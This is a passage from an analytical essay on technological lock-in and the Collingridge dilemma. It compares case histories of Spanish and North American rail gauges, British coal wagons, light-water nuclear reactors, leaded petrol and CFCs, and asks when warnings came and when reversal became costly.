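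Spanish engineers chose a gauge of about 5 feet 6 inches when the country exchanged little rail traffic with France. The difference from the French gauge mattered much more once Spain had joined the European market, but by then the network was large, and Puffert reported in 2001 that an estimated cost of 5 billion dollars had prevented conversion. That figure alone doesn't show that Spain was wrong to wait, since nobody had compared it with a similar estimate of the benefits.

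Spain has since built most of its high-speed lines to the standard gauge. In January 2025 the broad gauge still accounted for 70.5 per cent of the national network, or about 11,050 km, according to the *Informe sobre las barreras técnicas a la prestación de servicios ferroviarios* by the CNMC, the Spanish competition authority. European law required member states to assess by July 2026 whether to convert existing lines on the main corridors, but does not oblige them to convert. In *Tracking Europe's rail infrastructure* (2025), the campaign group Transport & Environment considers full conversion too expensive and recommends converting only those corridors.

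Some of that work is under way. In a tender notice in Spain's official gazette (BOE, *Anuncio de licitación*, 2026), the state rail company ADIF Alta Velocidad sought parts and technical help for changing the gauge of switches on the Mediterranean line north of Castellón. Whenever it renews track, Spain has also been laying sleepers that can hold a rail at either gauge. Like the Great Western's convertible carriages, these sleepers are an example of Collingridge's advice in practice.

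### Britain's coal wagons

Until the middle of the twentieth century, British railways carried coal in very small wagons. The American economist Thorstein Veblen ridiculed them in 1915 as "silly little bobtailed carriages" and blamed the terminals, sidings and handling equipment that Britain had built around them. The economic historian Peter Scott later estimated that larger, modern wagons controlled by the railways would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. He estimated that the investment would have returned about 24 per cent a year, counting the gains to everybody.

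Van Vleck, in *Delivering coal by road and rail in Britain* (1997), argued that the small wagons were not wasteful, because they suited small deliveries and saved coal merchants expensive haulage by road. Scott replied that few coal users benefited from small deliveries. Van Vleck's estimate of the potential saving was also lower because she assumed that the wagons' ownership and the rules governing them would stay the same. Puffert largely sides with Scott, and those rules do seem to have been a large part of the problem.

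Collieries and other private firms owned many of the wagons. This had suited the railways too in the mid-nineteenth century, and the government protected the owners with rules that made sense at the time. A railway had to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or compensate their owners. Compensation made wholesale replacement "financially unattractive", according to Scott (2001) in *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"*. A railway that replaced only some of the wagons would have saved little, because it would still have needed the old sidings and equipment for the rest. Replacing the wagons was therefore a poor investment for any railway company, even though it would have been very good for the country.

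The small wagons disappeared soon after the government nationalised the railways and the collieries in the late 1940s. The timing supports Scott's explanation, though nationalisation also changed much else. The wagons may even be an example of the remediable inefficiency (third-degree path dependence) that critics of the QWERTY story had asked for. Puffert leaves this open, because nobody has worked out what it would have cost to change the rules earlier.

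The age of a gauge explains little of the difference between these cases. Railways in the American South had used the 5-foot gauge for over fifty years when they abandoned it in two days. The number of owners matters, since each one has to agree or be paid, but three Australian governments did worse than the many southern companies. Those companies shared an organisation that could settle terms, and each could expect to profit. In Australia nobody could impose a way of dividing the costs, and in Britain the law gave wagon owners a claim that made the improvement unprofitable.

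### The warning of 1832

North American builders settled on their first gauges between 1830 and 1832. As early as January 1832, an unsigned article in the *American Rail-road Journal* warned that most of the lines then under construction would eventually meet, and that their different widths would cause "an infinitude of vexations, transfers and delays". The writer proposed that two or three of the main states fix a width by law, or that a few large companies agree on one, since the rest would probably follow.

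This warning meets a demanding standard. It identified the mechanism, and readers could check its premise against a map of planned routes. An alternative was also available, since any of the existing gauges would have worked. But most railway builders expected to carry only local traffic and ignored the warning.

The window for intervention closed in the 1850s. By then the 4-foot-10 network covered most of Ohio, and the 5-foot network ran from the Atlantic coast to the Mississippi, so no company could change gauge without cutting itself off from many others. The reversal took about twenty years, from 1866 to 1886, and cost little relative to the value of the railways. North American gauge is therefore evidence against the information problem. It shows only a mild form of the power problem, because owners had to coordinate but managed to do so once long-distance traffic made the effort worthwhile.

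The coal wagons come much closer to the full dilemma. If Veblen's 1915 complaint counts as the warning, it came decades after collieries had filled the network with small wagons, and the correction took another thirty years and a change of ownership. There may have been earlier complaints, which would weaken the case that people did not recognize the problem early on but would also mean that it took even longer to fix.

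## Light-water nuclear reactors

Light-water reactors use ordinary water to cool the nuclear fuel, and they produce most of the world's nuclear electricity. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that Collingridge saw nuclear power as the strongest example of his dilemma. It has all four of his marks of an inflexible technology. The owner of a nuclear plant who wants a different type of reactor has to build another plant, whereas the southern railways could move a rail three inches in a weekend.

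### Three types of reactor

A reactor splits uranium atoms, which gives off heat and neutrons, and the neutrons split more atoms. Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons so they are more likely to split another atom. All reactors need a coolant to carry the heat away and make steam.

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons. In one type, the pressurised-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water from boiling, and its heat makes steam in a second loop. In the other, the boiling-water reactor, the water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine. Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons, so the fuel has to be enriched, meaning it contains more of the easily split form of uranium than natural uranium does.

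Heavy-water reactors, which Canada uses, contain water made with a heavier form of hydrogen. This water absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water, so these reactors can run on natural uranium. Gas-cooled reactors generally use graphite as the moderator and carbon dioxide or helium as the coolant.

Operators can refuel many heavy-water and gas-cooled reactors without shutting them down, which makes it easier to produce plutonium for weapons. Governments that wanted plutonium therefore built these types first. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, as John Lindberg recounts in Nuclear Engineering International.

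### The Navy's choice

Engineers were considering about 100 reactor designs in 1955 and about 12 by 1958. In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan traced light water's success to the US Navy, which had chosen it for submarines before there was a civilian market.

The Navy tried two kinds of reactor for propulsion. One used pressurised water as the coolant, and the other, which it installed in the submarine USS *Seawolf*, used liquid sodium. Lindberg writes that the sodium reactor had better characteristics but was less reliable. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's programme, strongly favoured pressurised water, and the Navy adopted it for submarines and aircraft carriers.

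The Navy needed a reactor compact enough for a submarine, which a power station does not, so its reasons for choosing light water had little to do with cheap electricity. But the Navy paid for years of design work and operating experience with light water. In Arthur's model of competing designs, this would count as a series of early adoptions by a buyer whose preferences differed from those of most other buyers.

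### Seventy gigawatts on order

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a complete boiling-water plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price. Westinghouse soon offered its pressurised-water reactors on similar terms. Utilities ordered 13 plants at a fixed price, and one more at a capped price, before the two companies withdrew the offer in mid-1966. Both companies lost a lot of money on these plants. In the year and a half after the offer ended, utilities ordered 44 more plants, none at a fixed price.

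By the time Oyster Creek started commercial operation in late 1969, about 45 utilities had ordered or built nuclear plants. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), written for the US Department of Energy, calculated that utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity before the first full-scale commercial light-water plants came online. That is the output of about 70 large reactors, and those early orders included most of the nuclear plants operating in the United States in 2016.

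Buyers had some evidence, since several small light-water plants were running by 1963. But the largest produced around 200 megawatts, and utilities were soon ordering reactors five times that size.

The fixed prices explain much of the rush. They protected the first buyers from cost overruns. Later buyers seem to have treated those prices as a guide to what a plant would cost, although the manufacturers were selling at a loss. Congress had also limited a plant owner's liability for an accident. Demand for electricity was growing by almost 7 per cent a year, fast enough to double in just over a decade. A utility that waited six years to see how Oyster Creek performed would have had to build something else in the meantime, probably a coal plant.

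Utilities also expected larger reactors to produce cheaper power. The US Energy Information Administration later tested this, and Gillespie and colleagues reproduce its estimates. Doubling a reactor's capacity would have cut the cost per kilowatt by about a third if construction had taken no longer. But a reactor twice the size took about two thirds longer to build, and the delay was expensive enough that the larger reactor cost about 25 per cent more per kilowatt overall.

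Many of the buyers were also new to building nuclear plants. Of the 61 utilities that eventually had nuclear plants, about half had only one reactor, and few managed their own construction. General Electric's fixed-price plants cost an average of about $1,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while its plants finished after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 averaged nearly $6,000.

Orders practically stopped in 1975, as costs rose and growth in demand slowed, and utilities cancelled many plants they had already ordered. So utilities responded to rising costs by giving up on new reactors rather than trying a different type.

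### Whether light water was the worse design

Cowan considered light water inferior to the alternatives. Part of his evidence was the load factor, which is the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce running constantly at full power. Light-water reactors had a load factor of 63 per cent, against 73 per cent for heavy-water reactors, so a heavy-water plant would produce about 16 per cent more electricity than a light-water plant of the same capacity. Cowan also cited Canadian cost comparisons that favoured heavy water, and argued that the alternatives had wider safety margins. In a gas-cooled reactor, for example, the graphite can absorb a lot of heat if the cooling fails, which gives the operators more time.

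The load factors are weaker evidence than they look, because they depend on the operators as well as the reactor. American light-water plants have since reached load factors of around 90 per cent, which suggests that operators were still learning to run the plants when the figure was 63 per cent. Cowan could reply that heavy-water and gas-cooled reactors might have improved just as much with the same experience. He conceded that nobody can prove light water inferior. Settling the matter would have required developing the other designs on the same scale.

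In the American trials, light water did best. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, paid for experimental reactors of many types from the early 1950s. From 1955 it also helped utilities to build demonstration plants. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that light water was the most economical and reliable type in both programmes. Most of the alternatives did badly:

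| Demonstration plant | Type | Year completed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallam, Nebraska | Sodium coolant, graphite moderator | 1962 | Equipment failures; the Commission abandoned the design in 1964 |
| Piqua, Ohio | Organic liquid as coolant and moderator | 1963 | Long delay in starting; the Commission ended support for the design in 1963 |
| Fermi 1, Michigan | Sodium coolant, no moderator | 1963 | Core meltdown in 1966 |
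| Carolinas-Virginia | Heavy water | 1963 | Delays and operating problems |
| Peach Bottom 1, Pennsylvania | Helium coolant, graphite moderator | 1967 | Finished after the wave of orders had begun |

These results are strong evidence against the view that the United States passed over an obviously better reactor. A utility choosing a reactor in 1963 could visit a working light-water plant, but the American versions of the other designs were late, unfinished or in trouble.

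But the designs did not compete on equal terms. By the end of 1957 the United States had started seven experimental light-water reactors, counting the Navy's prototype, but only one sodium-graphite and one organic reactor. Engineers changed the sodium-graphite design considerably when they scaled it up for Hallam, and the changes caused many of the failures there. The Commission went ahead with Fermi 1 even though its own safety advisers wanted more research, and even though an earlier experimental reactor of that kind had melted down in 1955. One light-water demonstration plant, Pathfinder, also failed, because its engineers could not make an added steam superheater work.

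The trials show that light water was the most developed design in 1963, which is what a utility ordering a plant that year needed to know, but they can't show which design would have been best after equal investment. Canada kept its heavy-water reactors and ran them successfully, so at least one alternative was workable for a country prepared to develop it.

Light water is at most a case of second-degree path dependence, in the terms Liebowitz and Margolis used for QWERTY. It may have been the wrong choice, but nobody has shown that the people who chose it could have known that. There is much better evidence that American utilities committed to it too quickly, and that claim would hold even if light water was the best design available.

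### Safety without a change of design

Parson counts nuclear power's safety record as a success and objects to treating the technology as a failure of control. Collingridge and others in the 1970s had thought its risks almost unmanageable. The meltdown at Three Mile Island released so little radiation that it is projected to cause no deaths. Projected radiation deaths from the 2011 Fukushima accident also round to zero, though the evacuation caused deaths. The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people at the time, and Parson cites a projection of about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010.

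Parson accepts that people understood the risks poorly, because severe accidents are rare and have complicated causes, but he thinks strong control made up for this. Engineers could build several layers of protection into each plant. There were few plants, and technically competent organisations ran them. Everybody dreaded a large accident, so there was hardly any political opposition to strict rules. He calls this "embedded precaution" and concedes that it may have gone too far in places.

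This is a good argument, but it concerns changing the type of reactor. A regulator can demand better emergency cooling or more operator training without doing that. The light-water design could therefore be thoroughly entrenched without its dangers becoming uncontrollable. People could still add protection to nuclear plants later, which is what matters if the worry is about safety.

Safety changes may have made nuclear plants much more expensive. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission in the mid-1970s, required changes to finished plants and those under construction. Plants completed after 1985 cost on average more than three times as much as earlier ones. Gillespie and colleagues could not determine how much of the delay and expense came from safety rules and how much from poor management or the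 complexity of larger plants. But a safe and very expensive industry is still consistent with the power problem.

The type of reactor does sometimes matter for safety. Chernobyl's reactor was cooled by water but moderated by graphite, and its design could make a surge in power worse. The type also affects the two risks Parson regards as unresolved, nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons. Lindberg blames light-water reactors for using fuel poorly, since the industry treats 96 per cent of spent fuel as waste although other reactors could use it. Light-water reactors may carry less risk of diversion, because operators have to shut them down to remove fuel. Parson also warns that a few decades without many deaths may be too short a record for judging rare disasters.

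### When the choice closed

The United States chose the light-water design for civilian power in 1963, when utilities began to order such plants on commercial terms. The Navy had made its choice about ten years earlier.

The window for choosing another reactor type closed between 1967 and 1969. Utilities had ordered nearly 60 plants by the end of 1967, but the first of the large plants was only starting up in 1969. Orders are weaker evidence of commitment than finished plants because buyers can cancel them, as many did after 1975. But by the late 1960s manufacturers, builders and regulators had organised their work around light-water reactors, and a utility that wanted another type would have had to find a supplier willing to develop it.

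The warning date depends on the harm. People knew about the danger of a severe accident well before reactor orders began. In 1956 and 1957 General Electric and Westinghouse told Congress that they would not sell commercial reactors without protection from liability. A Westinghouse vice-president testified that "we cannot risk the financial stability of our company". These companies understood the technology best, and Congress responded to their warning by capping liability. So the information problem does not explain why the country accepted that risk.

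The cost problem became clear much later. Utilities could not know what large plants cost to build and run until they had finished some, and by then they had ordered dozens. The information problem was real, but the utilities had made it worse. If they had stopped after the fixed-price plants and waited for results, they would have learned the same facts with far less money committed. But they would also have burned more coal in the meantime, which would have harmed people.

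Britain had gas-cooled power reactors in operation from 1956, and Canada was developing heavy-water reactors. A workable alternative to light water therefore existed abroad while the United States could still have switched, though no American company was ready to sell one on the terms that General Electric offered for its light-water reactors.

Nuclear power comes close to the full dilemma on cost, because the evidence arrived after the commitment, when the owners of half-built plants could only pay more or write off what they had spent. The warning about accidents came early and later control worked, but nobody has been able to separate the cost of that control from the industry's other troubles.

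### New reactors in 2026

No country is going to convert its light-water plants to another design, so any reversal has to come from new plants. Lindberg describes three ways out of this kind of entrenchment, taken from Cowan and Staffan Hultén: a crisis in the existing technology, a change in regulation, or a niche market where a new design can be shown to work. Accidents had not pushed buyers towards other designs, and he expected a loss of confidence in light-water reactors to end nuclear construction altogether. He also saw regulation as an obstacle, because regulators had written their rules around light-water reactors.

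Regulation has since become a smaller obstacle in the United States. In March 2026 the NRC approved construction of Kemmerer 1 in Wyoming, a sodium-cooled reactor designed by TerraPower (NRC, 2026). This was the agency's first approval in over four decades of a commercial reactor that does not use light water, and the staff finished their technical review in under 18 months. The Office of Nuclear Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026) calls it the first such permit the NRC has ever issued.

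TerraPower started building the reactor in April and expects to finish by 2030, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). The project has federal support, but when construction began, no utility had announced a contract to buy its power.

In November the NRC issued a permit for four helium-cooled reactors at Dow's chemical site in Texas. The NRC (2026) counted it as the third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year. The reactors would supply steam as well as electricity, which makes the site a good example of a niche market. Their fuel has a coating that holds in radioactive material at very high temperatures, so the designers expect an emergency planning zone of only 400 metres, compared with 10 miles for conventional light-water plants. But World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR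 plant* (2026) reports that Dow has not decided whether to build them. Both this project and Kemmerer still need operating licences.

New light-water reactors are also receiving permits. In September the NRC approved construction of a small boiling-water reactor in Tennessee, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026).

The opportunity to change reactor design has therefore reopened slightly, but only for new plants. Kemmerer and the Texas reactors would together produce 665 megawatts, less than 1 per cent of American nuclear capacity. A developer can now get permission to build a different type of reactor without waiting for the rest of the industry to switch, but it still has to find a customer willing to pay for a first attempt. TerraPower has already agreed to supply Meta with up to eight more reactors by 2035, the first two as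 early as 2032. If Kemmerer opens on schedule in 2030, construction of those two will probably begin before anybody knows how well it runs.

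## Leaded petrol and CFCs

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), led the research that produced leaded petrol in 1921 and the first CFC refrigerant in 1928. Both products were cheap and solved a real problem, but they did serious harm around the world. Both look much easier to give up than a nuclear reactor, since a refinery can leave out an additive without demolishing its plant. Yet lead stayed in American petrol for more than seventy years, while governments agreed to cut CFCs thirteen years after the first warning.

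### A warning before the first sale

GM wanted to stop engine knock, which happens when part of the fuel in a cylinder explodes too early. Knock limits how far an engine can compress its fuel, which limits the engine's power. In December 1921 GM's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that 2 to 4 grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol prevented knock. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, reports that the lead needed to treat a gallon cost a penny.

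Doctors already knew that lead was one of the most common industrial poisons. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He reported that making the additive had poisoned several people and predicted that lead dust would hang in the air of busy streets. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, an assistant surgeon general then proposed experiments, but the director of the division responsible objected that they might take a year and thought ordinary use would show whether there was a risk.

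The Surgeon General then asked the chemical company DuPont, GM's partner, whether anybody had considered public health. Midgley replied that they had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. He expected the average street to have too little lead to detect. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

Clark's warning identified how lead would reach the public, and it drew on centuries of medical study of lead poisoning. The director's plan to learn from ordinary use could have worked for a harm that appeared quickly, but lead builds up slowly in the body, so somebody would have had to look for the harm.

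### The Bayway deaths and the 1925 conference

In late October 1924 five workers died at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant at Bayway, New Jersey. Another 35, out of a workforce of 49, suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Men had also died at the GM and DuPont plants, with much less publicity. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol.

The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines released a study of animals that had breathed leaded exhaust. It called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". GM had paid for the study. The company's first contract with the Bureau, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. But by August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had just formed to sell the additive, had obtained the right to approve any paper before publication. Alice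 Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on lead poisoning, pointed out that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate.

The Surgeon General called a conference for 20 May 1925. By then Ethyl had distributed about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol and suspended sales. Frank Howard, speaking for the company, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Hamilton answered that a factory could control its own conditions but nobody could control the whole country. Most of the public health officials there took neither side. The president of the American Public Health Association said that city health statistics gave no grounds for a ban.

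Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, was the additive's strongest critic. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech he gave that April, in which he predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". He came close to stating the Collingridge dilemma 55 years before Collingridge's book. But Henderson had also told reporters that one faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause "gas poisoning and mania" along the street. Nothing like that happened, and an official in 1925 had no easy way to tell which prediction was right.

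Henderson also told the conference that the Surgeon General had no authority to permit or forbid the additive, or even to spend public money investigating it without an act of Congress. He said the law would have covered petrol if it had been a food. So the federal government had no early control that it could later lose, although cities and states did.

### What the committee asked for

The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint an expert committee, whose seven members had about seven months to report. They studied 252 men, comparing drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with others who did not, and with workers in two plants where lead dust was a known hazard. They found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning among the men exposed to leaded petrol.

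To estimate exposure in the street, one committee member relied on a test by Ethyl's own laboratory, which suggested that 70 per cent of the lead stayed in the engine. An engine in regular use cannot retain lead at that rate for long, so the lead must eventually come out. Independent studies in the 1960s found far more lead in city air than the member had estimated.

In January 1926, Howell, Chesley and colleagues reported in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled distribution and use. They admitted that they had studied few people for a short time. They wrote that wider use might make the fuel more dangerous and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease. They insisted that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and asked for money from Congress so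 that the Surgeon General could continue it.

The committee made a reasonable decision on the evidence it had, and its approach resembles Collingridge's own advice. It allowed a trial, listed the ways its conclusion might be wrong and asked for continued checks, but the government never carried them out.

### Whether ethanol could have replaced lead

At the time of the conference, Midgley said that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could prevent knock, but Kovarik shows that he knew of others. In a 1922 paper Midgley had written that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce knock, and in an internal memo he called alcohol the "fuel of the future". A blend with 10 to 20 per cent ethanol worked as well as lead. The US Commerce Department reported in 1925 that two dozen other industrial countries used alcohol in motor fuel. Standard Oil itself sold a benzene blend in the Baltimore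 and Washington area.

It is harder to establish whether ethanol could have supplied the whole market. Ford, a competitor of GM, reported in 1925 that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to produce. A 10 per cent blend would therefore have contained 1 to 2 cents' worth of alcohol per gallon of fuel, not much more than a penny's worth of lead, and the alcohol would also have replaced some petrol.

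But Midgley calculated in 1923 that selling to a fifth of the market at a profit of 3 cents a gallon would earn $36 million a year. His figures imply a national market of about 6 billion gallons a year, so blending 10 per cent alcohol into all petrol would have required 600 million gallons of alcohol annually. Kovarik gives no evidence that distillers could have made that much at Ford's price. His evidence shows that the companies misled the conference and that a partial alternative existed, but not that the country could have done without lead at little cost in 1925.

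Midgley's calculation also explains why GM preferred lead. Any distiller could make alcohol, so GM could not expect to earn 3 cents on every gallon of an alcohol blend. In the dispute over QWERTY, Margolis and Liebowitz argued that the owner of a better design will pay to get it adopted, but here GM owned and promoted the harmful product.

### Robert Kehoe's threshold

Ethyl paid for the research that the committee had wanted the government to do. Robert Kehoe, the company's medical director, ran it from a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. From the 1920s to the 1960s he largely determined what doctors believed about lead. He held that people naturally absorb lead, that the body can get rid of it, that it does no harm below a certain level and that the public was far below that level. For adults he set the threshold at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood.

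Kehoe's argument depended on knowing how much lead was natural. At the 1925 conference he reported that even his control animals, which were supposed to receive no lead, had absorbed some. Henderson took this as a sign of how easily lead spreads. The geochemist Clair Patterson later developed strict methods to keep out contamination while measuring lead in meteorites to estimate the age of the Earth. With those methods he found a similar problem on a much larger scale. Earlier researchers had mistaken modern, polluted levels of lead for natural ones. In 1965 he wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead.

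Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding, and Kovarik reports that university board members from the oil industry pressed to have him fired. Later work on Arctic ice and ocean sediments supported Patterson's findings.

Kehoe's research was a kind of monitoring, but its funders would have lost their main product if it had found a serious error. In one respect it was worse than no monitoring, because officials could cite decades of reassuring results.

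### Taking the lead out

The Clean Air Act of 1970, rather than concern about lead poisoning, first gave carmakers a reason to want unleaded petrol. The Act required a 90 per cent cut in cars' emissions of three pollutants other than lead. GM proposed to achieve this with catalytic converters, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. GM had sold its share of Ethyl, the maker of the lead additive, in 1962, so it no longer had a stake in the product.

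Health officials made a separate case for limiting lead. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recall drafting the first health-based limit at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency issued it in December 1973, and Ethyl sued. A panel of judges threw out the limit in 1974, but the full court restored it in 1976, ruling that the Act did not require proof of actual harm.

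An average gallon of petrol contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973, and by 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams. The average blood lead level in young children fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 in 1996. Manufacturers also stopped using lead in house paint and food cans over this period, so the reduction in petrol lead does not explain the whole fall. The United States banned the last leaded petrol for road cars in 1996. That year the World Bank estimated that the health savings from a global phase-out were worth more than ten times the cost.

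Most of the European Union had followed by 2000, and poorer countries did so later. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* credits a partnership led by UN agencies with completing the phase-out. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

If the World Bank's estimate is even roughly right, leaded petrol was a remediable inefficiency by the 1990s, and probably well before. It is a far better example of one than QWERTY. Once the rules took effect, American refiners removed most of the lead in about a decade, roughly the time it takes to replace most of the cars on the road. The previous half century of delay had more to do with who controlled the evidence than with the difficulty of removing the lead.

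### CFCs and the ozone layer

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs, which are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, don't burn and are barely toxic. Midgley demonstrated this in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. This demonstration was accurate about the dangers it tested, unlike the one in 1924, when he washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, air conditioning and foam, and to clean electronics.

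*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* describes CFCs and leaded petrol as the same error, adopting an unproven technology without regard for its consequences. That seems unfair, because in 1930 nobody could measure CFCs in the open air and chemists were only starting to work out how the ozone layer forms. The British scientist James Lovelock first detected them around 1970, and in 1973 he wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.

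In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, published the mechanism of harm in *Nature*. Because CFCs hardly react with anything, they survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), and then gives it up to a free oxygen atom:

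Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine is released again after each reaction, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Since CFCs last for decades and take years to rise, the damage would continue long after people stopped releasing them.

Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and makers could easily switch to hydrocarbon gases, which were cheaper, or to simple pumps. Many customers stopped buying CFC sprays before the United States banned most of them in 1978. Several other countries also restricted them.

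Refrigeration, foam and solvents had no such cheap substitute, and those uses kept growing. The scientific case also seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 16 per cent, but in 1984 its estimate was only 2 to 4 per cent. A sceptic could then reasonably have argued that the spray-can ban had been enough.

In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted this, because the models left out chemical reactions that make chlorine far more destructive. These reactions take place on clouds that form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter. Molina and Rowland had been right about the mechanism, but nobody had foreseen how fast the damage would happen or where it would be worst.

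### Substitutes and a few producers

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that chlorine caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments turned this into a full phase-out, by 1996 in industrial countries and by 2010 elsewhere. Every country has since ratified the treaty, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO).

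A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont looked for substitutes after 1974 but largely stopped around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. The likely replacements cost several times as much, so no company could expect to sell them while CFCs remained legal. In 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits.

A treaty solved this problem much as the southern railway cartel had solved the gauge problem. It put every producer under the same limits, so a company that invested in substitutes would not lose customers to a cheaper competitor. Restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty discouraged anyone from staying out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reported that the parties agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund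 for the next three years.

The CFC makers also had something to gain, because they were well placed to sell the new refrigerants, while Ethyl's business depended on lead. This difference probably influenced how hard each industry fought more than the quality of the science did.

### Slow recovery

The world has now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, by the Secretariat's count. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), a UN-backed review, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 for most of the world, around 2045 over the Arctic and around 2066 over the Antarctic. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and the review estimated that controlling them will avoid between 0.5 and 1°C of warming by mid-century, compared with uncontrolled growth. The 2026 edition is due in full at the end of the year and may revise the recovery dates.

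The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 Antarctic hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which trapped cold air. Ozone levels inside the hole were still higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s. WMO reports that ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica have declined by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared.

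The controls have had gaps. Monitoring stations detected unexpected emissions of CFC-11, one of the main banned gases. Scientists traced at least half of them to one region, and emissions then fell substantially. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western et al., 2026) finds that emissions of these exempt chemicals are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that such emissions, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade. HFCs, which replaced CFCs in many uses, created another problem because some are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce HFCs too.

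### Dating the two cases

| | Leaded petrol in the United States | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Design choice | 1921–1923 | 1928–1930 |
| Warning date | October 1922 | June 1974 |
| Alternative | Before 1921, but unproven on a national scale | Before 1974 for spray cans; around 1990 for most refrigeration |
| Closing date | About 1930 | By the 1960s for refrigeration; perhaps never for spray cans |
| Reversal | 1973–1996 | 1978 for American spray cans; 1987–1996 in industrial countries |

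The closing date for leaded petrol is unusually well supported. Ethyl stopped sales for more than nine months in 1925 and 1926, and New York City kept its ban for over three years, so drivers could evidently manage without lead then. By 1930, according to Kovarik's figures, about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead. The closing dates for CFCs are rougher estimates, based on how many refrigerators and air conditioners depended on the chemicals.

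Leaded petrol is strong evidence against the information problem, although the critics of the 1920s did not foresee all of the harm. They worried mainly about lead poisoning in adults, and only in the 1970s did researchers such as Herbert Needleman establish that much smaller amounts impair children's learning. The critics knew enough to justify the monitoring that the committee requested, though perhaps not a permanent ban.

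With CFCs the information problem was real. The warning came more than forty years after the design choice, and no reasonable test in 1930 would have revealed the harm. The power problem was much milder than Collingridge would have predicted for a product with so many uses. Still, choosing CFCs was not a corrigible decision in his sense, because the harm was much harder to undo than the technology was to change. People corrected CFC production in about two decades, but the Antarctic ozone layer will not recover until the 2060s or later, since nobody can remove the gas already in the air.

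### Late lessons and false alarms

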